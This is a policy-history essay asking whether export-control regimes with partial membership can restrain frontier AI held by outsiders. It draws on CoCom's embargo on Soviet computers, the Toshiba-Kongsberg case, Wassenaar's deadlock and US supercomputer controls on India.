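# Can Supplier Regimes With Partial Membership Restrain Frontier AI Held by Outsiders?

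## How supplier regimes work and what it means to restrain an outsider

A supplier regime is a group of states that coordinate limits on exports of a technology, usually by informal agreement and through national law. Western governments formed the first modern one in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Later groups covered nuclear equipment, chemicals, missiles and conventional arms. Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China, and Japan and the Netherlands later joined it in restricting the machines that make them. China is both the target of that effort and an outsider to it. An outsider is any state that does not belong to the regime in question, so rival suppliers and transit countries can be outsiders too.

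Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, depends on specialised chips and model weights, both of which a government can try to keep from others. Developers use large numbers of chips to train and run the models, and the processing capacity the chips supply is known as compute. Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Each chip has to be manufactured and shipped, but weights are a file that a holder can copy exactly and send across a border over a network without passing customs. Nobody can reliably call a copy back, though its new owner still needs chips to run it.

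### Lists, licences and end users

States use export controls to oversee trade in military items and certain dual-use items, according to a 2026 background paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Dual-use items have both civilian and military applications. The US definition, which *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) takes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also covers uses in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement.

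Officials start from a control list, which describes goods by technical thresholds. The strictest category for missiles and drones begins at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and the licensing office looks at the item, the destination and the end user, the person or organisation that will finally use it. Thresholds leave ordinary trade alone, but a buyer can use them to work out exactly what to order without triggering controls. For that reason, all the present regimes have added "catch-all" controls, under which a government can demand a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects a forbidden use. EUNPDC eLearning's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a course for officials and students, notes that catch-alls work only as well as the intelligence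 about the buyer and the diligence of the seller.

Controlled goods can also be re-exported, meaning shipped onward from the country that first received them. Casey points out that a state may need foreign help to stop this even when no foreign company makes the product. The European Union has a similar problem inside its own market, where a good that one member state controls can move freely to another that does not control it adequately, and leave Europe from there.

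Know-how falls under the same laws as hardware. In *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, Brockmann (2019) found that intangible transfers of technology were on the agenda of at least three of the four regimes every year from 2015 to 2018, well before anyone proposed to control model weights.

None of the regimes is based on a treaty. Members make political commitments, and each then writes the common list into its own law, decides its own licence applications and prosecutes its own exporters. Two states with identical lists can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same customer, and other members have no court in which to challenge either decision. The regime has no legal authority over outsiders. Its members can control only what leaves their own territory or, where a state claims the power, what others do with goods and technology that originated there.

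### The regimes and their absentees

| Regime | Founded | Covers | Members | Absent among the US, China, Russia and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, dissolved 1994 | Military, nuclear and dual-use goods | 17 | Soviet Union and China (its targets), India |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | Nuclear and nuclear-related items | 48 | India |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons inputs | 42 states and the EU | China, Russia |
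| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 | China |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | China |

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of most NATO members, Japan and Australia that maintained an embargo on the communist states. Members could export the most sensitive items to those states only if every member agreed (Ford, 2022, *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*). Seven suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a buyer could turn civilian imports into a bomb. The Australia Group was formed because Iraq had used chemical weapons made from commercially traded ingredients against Iran. The seven largest industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles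 that could deliver nuclear weapons. After the Cold War, the Wassenaar Arrangement took over CoCom's subject matter, but it was not directed against the communist states and admitted Russia as a member.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three supplier regimes. According to SIPRI, those applications stalled because members distrusted China's record as a supplier of sensitive technology, and China lost interest. India, by contrast, has joined those three regimes but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China rejected its candidacy in 2016.

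Supplier regimes face a dilemma over whom to admit. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* contrasts the Australia Group, whose like-minded members agree more easily but leave China and Russia free to supply the same goods under their own rules, with regimes that admitted a major supplier and brought its disputes inside. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, notes that Washington and Moscow could cooperate on nuclear exports even during the Cold War because both wanted fewer nuclear states. Both already had the weapon and were trying to deny it to third parties. By contrast, a regime that denies AI chips to China asks a great power to accept its own exclusion.

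### Why Wassenaar has not become the vehicle for AI controls

On paper, Wassenaar is the obvious regime for controlling AI hardware, because it is the one for dual-use technology and many non-members copy its list. But all 42 members must agree to every change to the list, and Russia has blocked major additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that expelling a member would itself require unanimity, including Russia's vote.

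Even without the veto, Wassenaar would be a poor fit. Adding an item to its control list can take about three years, and chip designers release new products faster than that. Its criteria also weigh against listing items that non-members can already supply, and Brockmann remarked that China's growing capabilities make that test much harder to meet. Ford objects that the founders designed the regime with Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea in mind, small states at the edge of the international order, and not to restrain a large and sophisticated rival. They assumed that the great powers had stopped competing.

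The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) shows the results. Members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights from the control lists. The changes it lists do not include AI chips.

Governments have bypassed the blockage by separately enacting the same controls, a practice nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one". In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces most US controls on civilian and dual-use goods, imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment, a technology for making high-performance chips and some metal 3D printers. It exempted exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules from the licence requirement. CSIS counted eleven such countries, nine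 of them in Europe, though not all qualified for every item.

The EU followed in 2025, relying on a law that lets the European Commission update the common list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) describes how the Commission treated the blocked proposals as such commitments, even though Wassenaar had never formally adopted them. Wassenaar is therefore still useful as a place where experts work out the technical text. SIPRI makes this point in its defence, and it seems right.

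The workaround does not include a common policy on China. The parallel lists require a licence, but each government still decides whom to refuse. CSIS reported that European governments were wary of any new regime that would explicitly target China. American controls on chips for China have often gone beyond what the regimes agreed, and the US government has become less interested in the meetings. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

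### Four things "restrain" can mean

Officials who want export controls to restrain an outsider may be hoping for any of four results, and a control can achieve one without achieving the others.

Governments in a supplier regime may want to prevent the outsider from ever acquiring the capability. Brockmann writes that export controls alone will not stop a determined state with even modest industry from getting missiles or nuclear weapons. Governments may instead want delay, meaning the extra time the outsider needs because of the controls. Casey cites A. Baskaran, who concluded in a study of India's space programme that a target prepared to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually acquire the capability. Fifteen years still gives governments time for inducements, sanctions, negotiation or, more controversially, sabotage. The value of a delay also depends on the technology.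 One year matters little to a reactor programme but a good deal in AI, where a leading model may be outdated within months.

Controls can also limit scale. A laboratory with a few thousand chips may be able to train a good model but not to serve it to a hundred million users or run as many experiments as its next model requires. Similarly, Brockmann finds that controls can slow a state's development of the next generation of a missile it already has.

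The remaining sense of "restrain" concerns what the holder of a powerful model does with it, such as whether it tests the model before release, connects it to weapons, or posts the weights for anyone to download. Denying inputs has little effect on these choices. A developer short of chips has fewer or weaker models but is as free as before to decide what to do with them. It might even cut back on safety testing, which also takes compute.

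Suppliers influence how their goods are used when they sell on conditions. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required buyers of its most sensitive items to place all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. A state that members have cut off has accepted no conditions and has no supply left to lose, so members that deny sales give up much of the influence they would have had by selling on conditions. The prospect of renewed sales may still give them some influence. The Trump administration has used its export controls to bargain with China, but in negotiations over trade.

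### Why members sell anyway, and what to ask of a regime

Every regime faces a collective-action problem, in which each participant does better by breaking a rule that all of them would be better off keeping. In a hypothetical regime of ten members, suppose each could make one sale to the target at a profit of 100, and each sale does 300 worth of damage to security, spread evenly over the ten. A member that sells earns 100 and bears 30 of the resulting damage, so selling leaves it 70 better off whatever the other nine do. If all ten therefore sell, each earns 100, suffers 300 in damage and ends up 200 worse off than if nobody had sold.

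If a supplier outside the regime will fill the order when the members refuse, the damage happens anyway, and the member that held back has given up its 100 for nothing. Exporters make this argument to their governments, and it is often fair. Real sales are less clear-cut. Casey observes that when members withhold a good that is available elsewhere, they may still raise its price to the target by shrinking the supply. But he also notes that tight coordination makes the remaining unfriendly supplier more important.

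Nuclear suppliers can be tempted to attract customers by demanding less of them. Ford reports that the United States and Japan insist that customers accept the stricter form of international inspection, while China, Russia and South Korea do not, and that their looser terms are a selling point. All five countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

To try to keep members from undercutting each other's refusals, supplier regimes have them share news of the sales they deny. In most regimes, members pledge to consult any member that has denied a sale before approving it themselves. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a member that approves such a sale need only inform the one that refused it. The system depends on members being open with each other, but in 2002 the US General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, found that many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were not sharing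 even basic information.

The same questions apply to any regime, past or present. How much of the world's supply do the members control? A handful of governments that control a chokepoint, a stage of production with very few suppliers, have a power that forty could not exercise over a common product. How much leakage occurs through smuggling, theft, transit countries or remote use? How often do members defect by selling, licensing or tolerating what they agreed to deny? Does a supplier outside the regime backfill by selling what the members will not? Can the target turn to indigenous production, making the item or an adequate substitute itself?

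Controls can cause that last outcome, because customers look for alternatives when they come to see a supplier as unreliable. The US Defense Department concluded in 2007 that American restrictions on satellites had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build space industries that now compete for the same buyers. Some analysts dispute this finding.

The sixth question, how much delay resulted, is the hardest to answer. Delay is the gap between when the target reached a capability and when it would have done so without the controls, which nobody can observe. A target may lag because of the embargo or because its own industry was badly run. The economic cost of the controls is also uncertain. A 2000 Congressional Research Service survey of earlier studies put the direct loss to the United States from its export controls at between 0.007 and 0.2 percent of national output, and described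 the longer-run effects as even more uncertain.

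## CoCom and Soviet access to computers and machine tools, 1949 to 1994

CoCom's members tried for 45 years to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, and US agencies kept detailed records of how the Soviets responded. Several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade, so they settled for a "gentlemen's agreement" and met quietly in Paris.

### How CoCom decided

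CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear energy and dual-use goods, according to *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of a 1987 study by the US National Academies. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item. A government could license sales of the least sensitive items to the Soviet bloc at its own discretion, but for the rest it had to request an exception in Paris, which also required unanimous agreement.

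Marks (2023) notes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that CoCom's unanimity rule, unlike Wassenaar's, let members veto each other's exports, and that the United States used this veto most. One doubtful government could therefore keep the embargo in place. It could also keep an obsolete item on the list, which the National Academies panel objected to in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. A single refusal might oblige the other members to nominally support a control they no longer believed in and would enforce half-heartedly. Members argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military before agreeing in the mid-1980s to lift controls on the less powerful ones.

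During the détente of the 1970s, governments requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States requested the most, and many abroad thought it was trying to get into the Soviet market first. The panel looked for evidence that Washington had used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. But some sales did harm. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno recount how the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped Soviet factories improve the guidance of ballistic missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to allow no more exceptions for the Soviet Union. They had embargoed China more strictly than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but by 1985 they were speeding up exceptions for China.

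The ball-bearing grinders illustrate a problem that the Bucy Report, written for the US Defense Department, raised in 1976. A country that imports a grinder can make bearings for years instead of using up an imported supply. The report therefore recommended shifting controls from finished products to the know-how for designing and manufacturing them. In practice, this also meant controlling "keystone" equipment, the National Academies' term for the few machines on which a whole production line depends. The Defense Department later drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

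Know-how is harder to confine than products because civilian and military factories use the same manufacturing skills, whereas a finished computer has an identifiable buyer, either military or civilian. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that their widespread use would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology, reasoning that would make almost any computer strategic.

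### Copying IBM and DEC

In 1969 the Soviet Union and five East European allies agreed to develop a common family of computers, called Ryad, modeled on the IBM System/360, the most successful computer line of the decade. Following a proven design avoided much of the risk of developing their own, and they hoped to run IBM's software. A survey in an American computing journal, *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), describes the family as effectively a reverse engineering of the 360. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) is more qualified, reporting that no Ryad model exactly replicated an IBM one.

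Soviet engineers could follow IBM's designs but could not always make the parts. They based their circuits on a Texas Instruments series, and their first circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. Production problems then forced them to change the design, which slowed the circuits, so they added a transistor to each one to recover the speed. Because the Soviet parts differed from IBM's, their timing did too, which made IBM's microcode (the lowest layer of software, which directs the circuits step by step) practically useless. Soviet programmers had to write their own for each machine.

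IBM's operating systems transferred more successfully, but Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate them as IBM had taken to write them. The system commands stayed in English, and operators at some sites needed dictionaries.

Copying could also mislead Soviet designers. For one of the larger Ryad models, they chose twelve-layer circuit boards, which Western engineers had praised in print. But American manufacturers had found such boards hard to produce and typically used no more than four layers for similar work. Some of the Soviet machines ran barely or not at all for long periods after installation.

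The CIA concluded that IBM's technical information had helped the Ryad developers more than studying actual IBM machines had. The developers got much of this information legally. Soviet organisations owned IBM computers that the company had exported under licence, and could take part in SHARE, the users' group through which IBM's customers exchanged programs.

The KGB supplied more. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, reproduces a Soviet request from the mid-1970s for manuals to several models of the IBM 370, the successor to the 360. The request came through the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development and had about half a billion roubles a year to buy foreign documents and single pieces of hardware. In the early 1980s the commission obtained a machine for testing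 memory chips. Soviet engineers copied the design, which by the white paper's estimate saved them several hundred man-years of work.

The Soviet Union modeled its smaller computers on the PDP-11, a line of minicomputers from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 could run DEC's software without modification. In 1981 ten Soviet managers and engineers received a State Prize for developing the two machines.

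The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the lag mainly by comparing the dates on which equivalent civilian products first reached customers.

| Equipment | US model | Soviet counterpart | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | IBM 360 and 370 | Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 | 7–8 years |
| Minicomputers | DEC PDP-11 | SM-3 and SM-4 | 4–6 years |
| Microprocessors | Intel 8080A and others | K580 and others | 4–6 years |
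| Memory chips | Several makers | Several types | 3–5 years |
| Magnetic disks | Several makers | Several types | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | Cray-1 (1976) | None before 1985 at the earliest | At least 9 years |

First-delivery dates make the Soviet Union look less far behind than it was, because they don't show how many machines followed. By the end of 1981, customers around the world had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s, while the more optimistic forecast for Soviet output of the SM-4 that year was 1,500. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. It thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few, but all other users had to wait.

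American agencies disagreed about whether the gap was growing. In both 1980 and 1985 the CIA expected the Soviet computer industry to fall further behind. The Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union roughly 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and saw no sign that it was catching up. The Defense Department's later figure matches what the CIA found for microprocessors. But the trend mattered more for policy than the size of the gap, because a shrinking lead was the best argument for the tighter controls the Defense Department wanted.

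### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s, Soviet buyers were looking for large computer-controlled milling machines that could cut ship propellers very precisely. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had turned them down before. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered when it learned that French firms were already selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government later justified those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

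Toshiba Machine made the sale with the Japanese trading house Itochu and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, which provided the computer controls. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the equipment got past the licensing offices because the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control, and the Norwegian ministry listed its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. Nobody took the usual precaution of routing the goods through a third country. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where the suppliers were still updating and adjusting the software between 1982 and 1984.

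According to Lind and Mastanduno, American intelligence analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had more sophisticated propellers than any the Soviet Union had made before, and investigators traced them to the two companies. An employee of a Japanese trading firm had already warned CoCom by letter in late 1985.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers on the steps of the Capitol. Marks recounts that in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. It also barred both firms and Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from doing business with the US government for the same period. Toshiba could still sell to American consumers. The law also let the Attorney General sue foreign companies for the cost of restoring American military preparedness. By one estimate, tracking the quieter submarines would cost up to $8 billion.

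Lind and Mastanduno, Marks, and Galeev and Sastry all treat the link between the machines and the quieter submarines as established, but it may have been less direct than they suggest. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the Toshiba machines were running, and the French machines could have done some of the same work. A submarine's pumps and gears also make noise, which a better propeller does not reduce. Espionage helped the Soviet navy too, since the Walker spy ring sold it American naval secrets until 1985. The machines probably contributed, but it is hard to justify attributing the whole $8 billion to them.

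Other breaches of the embargo caused much less fuss, and Galeev and Sastry think that rivalry with Japanese industry partly explains the American reaction. Still, the case Congress picked mattered, because a milling machine could make propellers once it was installed and running, whereas a computer was of limited use to Soviet industry until its engineers had learned to reproduce it in quantity. The Bucy Report had recommended guarding equipment like the milling machine.

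### Bargains with the neutral suppliers

Sweden, Switzerland and Austria belonged to neither NATO nor CoCom. They interested the Soviet Union because they made advanced goods and could import more from CoCom members. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* describes Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point reportedly ran more than 75 front companies. In 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven DEC VAX computers, useful for designing chips, that he had bought through firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through. In 1986 a shipment of computers worth tens of millions of dollars went through Belgium to a Turkish buyer in Austria, where officials caught it. Investigators reported that some components had already reached the Soviet Union.

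Under American law, a non-member that adopted controls equivalent to CoCom's would get the same licensing treatment as a member. American companies could ship it the less sensitive controlled goods under a general licence, without applying separately for each sale, and other applications would be approved automatically after 15 or 30 days. This gave countries whose industries relied on American components a reason to adopt such controls.

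In return, the United States wanted the non-member to stop re-exports of CoCom goods to the Soviet bloc, monitor how Soviet-bloc buyers used any goods it was allowed to re-export, and help with enforcement. The United States also wanted the country to control its own equivalent products. The National Academies found that by 1987 no country had come close to accepting all of these terms. The European neutrals agreed to control selected goods that originated in CoCom countries but usually left their own products uncontrolled. The agreements therefore reduced leakage through the neutrals but did little to prevent backfill by them.

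The panel advised CoCom to compensate by continually adjusting its thresholds to match the cooperation it could get from non-members. *Balancing the National Interest*, the panel's full 1987 study, also urged the government to negotiate agreements with neutral countries that covered their own goods, with incentives that grew as those countries did more.

In 1988 Congress offered a larger reward. The president was to certify countries whose export controls met a set standard, and American exports to them would then need almost no licences. Three years later the government had not certified any country, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

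### How much delay the embargo caused

The lags in the CIA's table don't measure how far the embargo set the Soviet Union back, because it would have trailed by some margin anyway. Two judgements from the period, both reported by Lind and Mastanduno, come closer to measuring the embargo's effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own department's programme, and "contributed" leaves open how much of the lead the controls produced. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet technology imports, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

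The CIA judged that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for military purposes. Critics can cite this as proof that CoCom's controls leaked. It also suggests that denial had some effect where members practised it, since stricter enforcement would presumably have slowed the Soviet Union down.

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that denial mattered much. They argue that the Soviet Union obtained most of the technology it needed but fell behind because its enterprises could not reproduce, spread and improve on it. Documents that a KGB officer code-named Farewell passed to the West in 1981 support the first half of this argument. They recorded more than 3,500 requests that Soviet collectors had fully satisfied between 1976 and 1980. About 70 percent of the items acquired in the West were under export control. The National Academies panel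 warned, however, that the officials behind the documents might have exaggerated their successes.

A factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, is good evidence that the Soviet Union could struggle to produce computer memory even when nobody denied it the technology. A Japanese company built the plant to make plated-wire memory, which withstands radiation, and handed it over with extensive documentation in December 1976. The company stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period. In its report, the CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

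The CIA gave many reasons why Soviet computing trailed, but export controls were not among them. Managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk missing them by trying a new process. Secrecy kept institutes from learning what others had already done. Some officials worried that computers would loosen the state's control of information. Even stolen machines went to waste. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer and bid against each other.

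East Germany was under the same embargo but did better than the Soviet Union. Its first Ryad model ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and CIA analysts who examined one of its circuit boards thought the workmanship was close to Western standards. This suggests that weaker domestic skill explains part of the Soviet lag. The comparison is imperfect because the East Germans had better access to Western technology through West Germany.

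The absorption argument is less convincing for weapons, which were CoCom's main concern. Soviet military projects got priority for money, materials and scientists, and the National Academies panel found that in many categories the weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. The missile industry used the bearing grinders, and the milling machines at the Leningrad shipyard worked as intended. The failure to absorb technology was also only partial outside the military. Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, writes that the country owed part of its economic growth to absorbing technology already in use elsewhere.

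Denial can make absorption harder, so the two explanations overlap. The National Academies panel observed that American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product in their own foreign subsidiaries, even with every detail of the process. Soviet engineers who worked from a smuggled sample had no supplier to ask and no dependable source of spare parts. The embargo probably caused some of what looks like incompetence, but Yerevan shows that it did not cause much of it. On balance, Lind and Mastanduno seem right about civilian computing, where the Soviet Union needed hundreds of thousands of machines. Their argument is weaker for machine tools, because a few were enough.

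### The growth of the lists and the quarrels among allies

Drawing on CoCom, Lind and Mastanduno also argue that control lists expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. They add that the effort to hold members together damages alliances.

CoCom's lists grew when tension rose and shrank when it eased. In the early years they were broad enough to include typewriters. The members settled on a narrow embargo in the 1960s, which Lind and Mastanduno think worked reasonably well. Washington relaxed its controls further during détente, then pressed for wider ones after the invasion of Afghanistan. The review that ended in 1985 added robotics, some machine tools, chipmaking equipment and software, but dropped controls on simpler computers. There is better evidence that long lists did harm than that the lists grew steadily. Officials in Europe and Asia told the National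 Academies panel that CoCom was trying to control more than it could enforce.

The allies' worst quarrel was over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign companies that used American technology, including several with pipeline contracts. European governments told their companies to ignore the order and deliver. The French foreign minister accused the United States of economic warfare against its allies. Even so, the same governments agreed at CoCom meetings in 1982, 1983 and 1985 to tighten licensing and enforcement. They objected to American claims over their companies and to the use of trade as political punishment, but they accepted that Soviet acquisition of advanced dual-use technology was a military threat. The panel judged CoCom "reasonably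 effective, albeit imperfect" at the end of this period.

Galeev and Sastry go further, writing that for all intents and purposes CoCom worked, and Marks thinks it only a slight exaggeration to say that export controls, together with NATO, played the key role in winning the Cold War. Marks points out that Russia after 1989 resembled the America of the early 1950s, but central planning would explain that at least as well as the embargo does. Marks also concedes that the Soviet and Chinese governments made the task easier by choosing to trade little with the West.

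The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) attributes CoCom's success more to its circumstances than to its design. The members saw the same enemy, and the United States produced nearly 40 percent of the world's output in 1960 and controlled much of the advanced technology. The embargo also cost members little, because trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded a tenth of their total. Lind and Mastanduno stress that China, by contrast, trades heavily with every likely member of a new regime, and that its companies are far better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were.

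## Supercomputer controls on India and China

While CoCom was still arguing over which computers to deny the Soviet bloc, the United States and Japan made a separate arrangement for supercomputers and applied it to countries outside the bloc, including India. This arrangement is the closest precedent for controls on AI chips because officials were restricting access to processing power and eventually used a numerical threshold to do it, as they do now.

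### Two makers and a moving threshold

American companies made almost all the world's supercomputers until Japanese competitors appeared in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their exports. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, recount that for seven years the arrangement covered a list naming the ten or so most powerful machines. The Commerce Department published no rules and settled the conditions of each sale informally with the manufacturer. New models came under control once they exceeded 100 million floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second. American manufacturers came to suspect that the decisions were arbitrary and that the Japanese government was more lenient with their Japanese rivals.

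In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculate a machine's Mtops from its hardware, without running a test. The White House (1991) announced strict safeguards for exports to countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India, and said the two governments would consult before each such sale. Safeguards could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded the machine's activity, and limits on who could use it.

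An arrangement between two governments avoided most, but not all, of CoCom's bargaining. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500. At one point the State Department proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan agreed to an acceptable level, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against nuclear proliferation, was urging Japan to resist the US government.

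Ordinary computers kept catching up with the threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the increases that followed:

| Year | Threshold (Mtops) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian ones | Licences for India, China and similar destinations |
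| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

By 2004 a new desktop computer managed 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, which is 30 to 60 times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

### A Cray for the monsoon

In 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, told Ronald Reagan that India needed a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Reagan agreed, although the National Security Council and other agencies tried to talk him out of it, according to an article on Magzter about a memoir by the meteorologist Jagadish Shukla. The machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they reached a tentative agreement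 on safeguards in December 1986.

India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. Washington thought it too sophisticated to sell to India, and in October 1987 India settled for a lesser model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. That model, the X-MP/14, had one processor and a list price of about $10 million. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* reports that Shukla has since called it "a very ordinary computer".

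The United States had barred the use of the Cray supercomputer at India's weather centre for space and nuclear research, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. Geospatial World reports that an American appointee at the centre monitored who came in and what they were processing. India's space agency needed 12 to 18 hours to process a single airborne radar image on its own mainframe, but it could not use the Cray because the appointee was there.

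This is a rare case of a supplier controlling how a foreign buyer used computing power, and the conditions seem to have kept the Cray on weather work. But the conditions did not restrain computers that India built itself. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research group, the two kinds of user that most worried Washington, each developed their own machines.

### What PARAM could and could not do

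The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to design a supercomputer. Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer* attributes the decision to the American restrictions. They were probably the main reason, but Indian engineers already had some relevant experience. Goodman and colleagues date the first Indian multiprocessor, a small machine with four Intel chips, to 1986, before the Cray negotiations had finished. The dispute helped turn scattered laboratory work into a national programme. According to Patnaik, an Indian computer scientist, four other state laboratories were soon building parallel machines.

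C-DAC introduced its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. Its peak speed was one billion floating-point operations per second. On paper, that made it about twice as fast as the two-processor Cray X-MP that Washington had refused to sell, which peaked at a little over 200 million per processor. PARAM's designers reached this speed by linking large numbers of transputers, British microprocessors with built-in connections for passing data to one another. India could not manufacture such chips, but it could buy them on the open market because the embargo covered the finished supercomputer but not its parts.

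PARAM's peak speed was misleading, though, because a parallel machine reaches its peak only if the work divides evenly among the processors. Suppose a machine has 256 processors, each capable of 4 million operations per second, which gives it about the same peak as PARAM. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, the machine is only 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/256), or 9.7, times as fast as one of its processors, which is less than 40 million operations per second. If only a hundredth has to run in sequence, it reaches nearly 290 million. The Cray seldom reached its peak either, but it depended much less on dividing up the work, because each of its processors was some fifty times faster.

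PARAM therefore suited problems that break into nearly independent parts, such as some kinds of image analysis. It was a poorer substitute for the Cray on problems where every part of the calculation repeatedly uses results from the others, such as weather forecasting, which India had wanted the Cray for. Programmers also had to rewrite existing software for the new design, and in the mid-1990s C-DAC employed more than a hundred people on software.

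India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) kept buying American computers. It says it acquired new Crays in 2001 and 2006, and then machines from IBM. Parallel clusters eventually replaced the original Cray (Dhekne 2005). Dhekne gives that machine's model as the X-MP/216, which had two processors, so India apparently obtained a second processor at some point after the refusal.

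C-DAC's machines were cheap, and by 1995 customers had installed more than 30 of them in India and five other countries, including Russia, according to Goodman and colleagues. India, an outsider that could not buy the supercomputer it wanted, had become a small exporter of supercomputers in less than a decade.

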